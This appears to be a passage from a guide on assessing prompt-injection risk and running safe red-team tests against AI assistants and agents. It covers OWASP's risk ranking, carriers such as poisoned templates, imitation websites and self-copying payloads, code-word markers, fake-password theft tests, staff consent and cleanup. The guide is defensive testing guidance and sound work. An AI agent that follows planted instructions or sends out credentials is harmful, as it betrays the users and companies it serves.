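OWASP's latest list (2026) ranks risks rather than describing attacks. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote by practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking, and incidents from public vulnerability databases made up the rest. Of the 7,714 incidents, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. The list also covers delivery under other entries, including supply chain risks in fourth place and vector and embedding weaknesses in ninth.

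OWASP attributes the low incident count to teams' efforts to fight prompt injection. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because victims don't notice attacks, or because vulnerability databases mostly record product flaws rather than attacks on users. Neither the vote nor the count shows which route is most likely to work against a particular company. OWASP also has a separate list for agents, and Invicti advises anyone deploying something close to an agent to use both lists.

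A team could use ATLAS to check that it hasn't forgotten a route, and McHugh's fields to record what it changed between tests. It will still need to describe plainly who planted what and who had to act, because none of the labels covers all of this.

### Running the tests safely

Most tests need only a harmless marker, such as a request to include a meaningless code word in the answer, to show whether the model followed the text. ICML's two phrases worked this way. If each carrier has a different code word, the team can also tell which one succeeded. Like ICML's phrases, though, a marker test can overestimate the success of a more harmful payload. To test for theft, the team can put fake passwords in a test account and watch whether they reach a server the company owns.

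The team should test on isolated copies of real systems. For example, it can put a poisoned template in a library that only test accounts can open, or host an imitation website on an internal network. Payloads that copy themselves need even stricter isolation, because a single shared draft could spread them outside the test.

Nobody should plant test payloads on public pages, because strangers' agents could read them and web archives could keep copies after the team deletes the originals. AIR says its harmless test skill spread widely from a public marketplace. Public experiments also make real attacks harder to count in scans like Google's.

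A closed copy can't show whether an agent would have found the page by itself. To estimate that without planting anything, the team can give the agent typical tasks on the real web and record the pages it opens. The team can then work out which of those pages accept text from strangers and which search results an attacker might outrank.

Tests on staff need consent. Employees could volunteer, or agree in advance that test files may arrive sometime in the next few months. A warning will probably make them more careful, so the measured upload rate may be too low, but that is better than deceiving people who never agreed to be tested. The company should also promise to report only group totals and not to discipline anyone for uploading a test file. ICML did punish reviewers, but it was enforcing a rule they had accepted, not measuring how people behave.

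Sometimes the team doesn't need to deceive anyone. It can check the logs of the company's approved assistant to see how often people upload outside documents, and it can ask about personal accounts in an anonymous survey.

Cleaning up is easier if the team keeps a register of every carrier, its location and its code word. After the test, the team can delete the files, their chunks in search indexes, any saved memories and any drafts made from them, then search for the code words to check that nothing remains. The help desk should also have the register during the test, because an employee who finds hidden text may otherwise blame the document's apparent author.

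If the team finds a flaw in a commercial product, it should tell the vendor before publishing, because other customers probably have the same flaw. The contract for the test should specify who reports a flaw and how long the vendor has to respond. The team should also tell the company's staff what it did, including employees who didn't upload any files.
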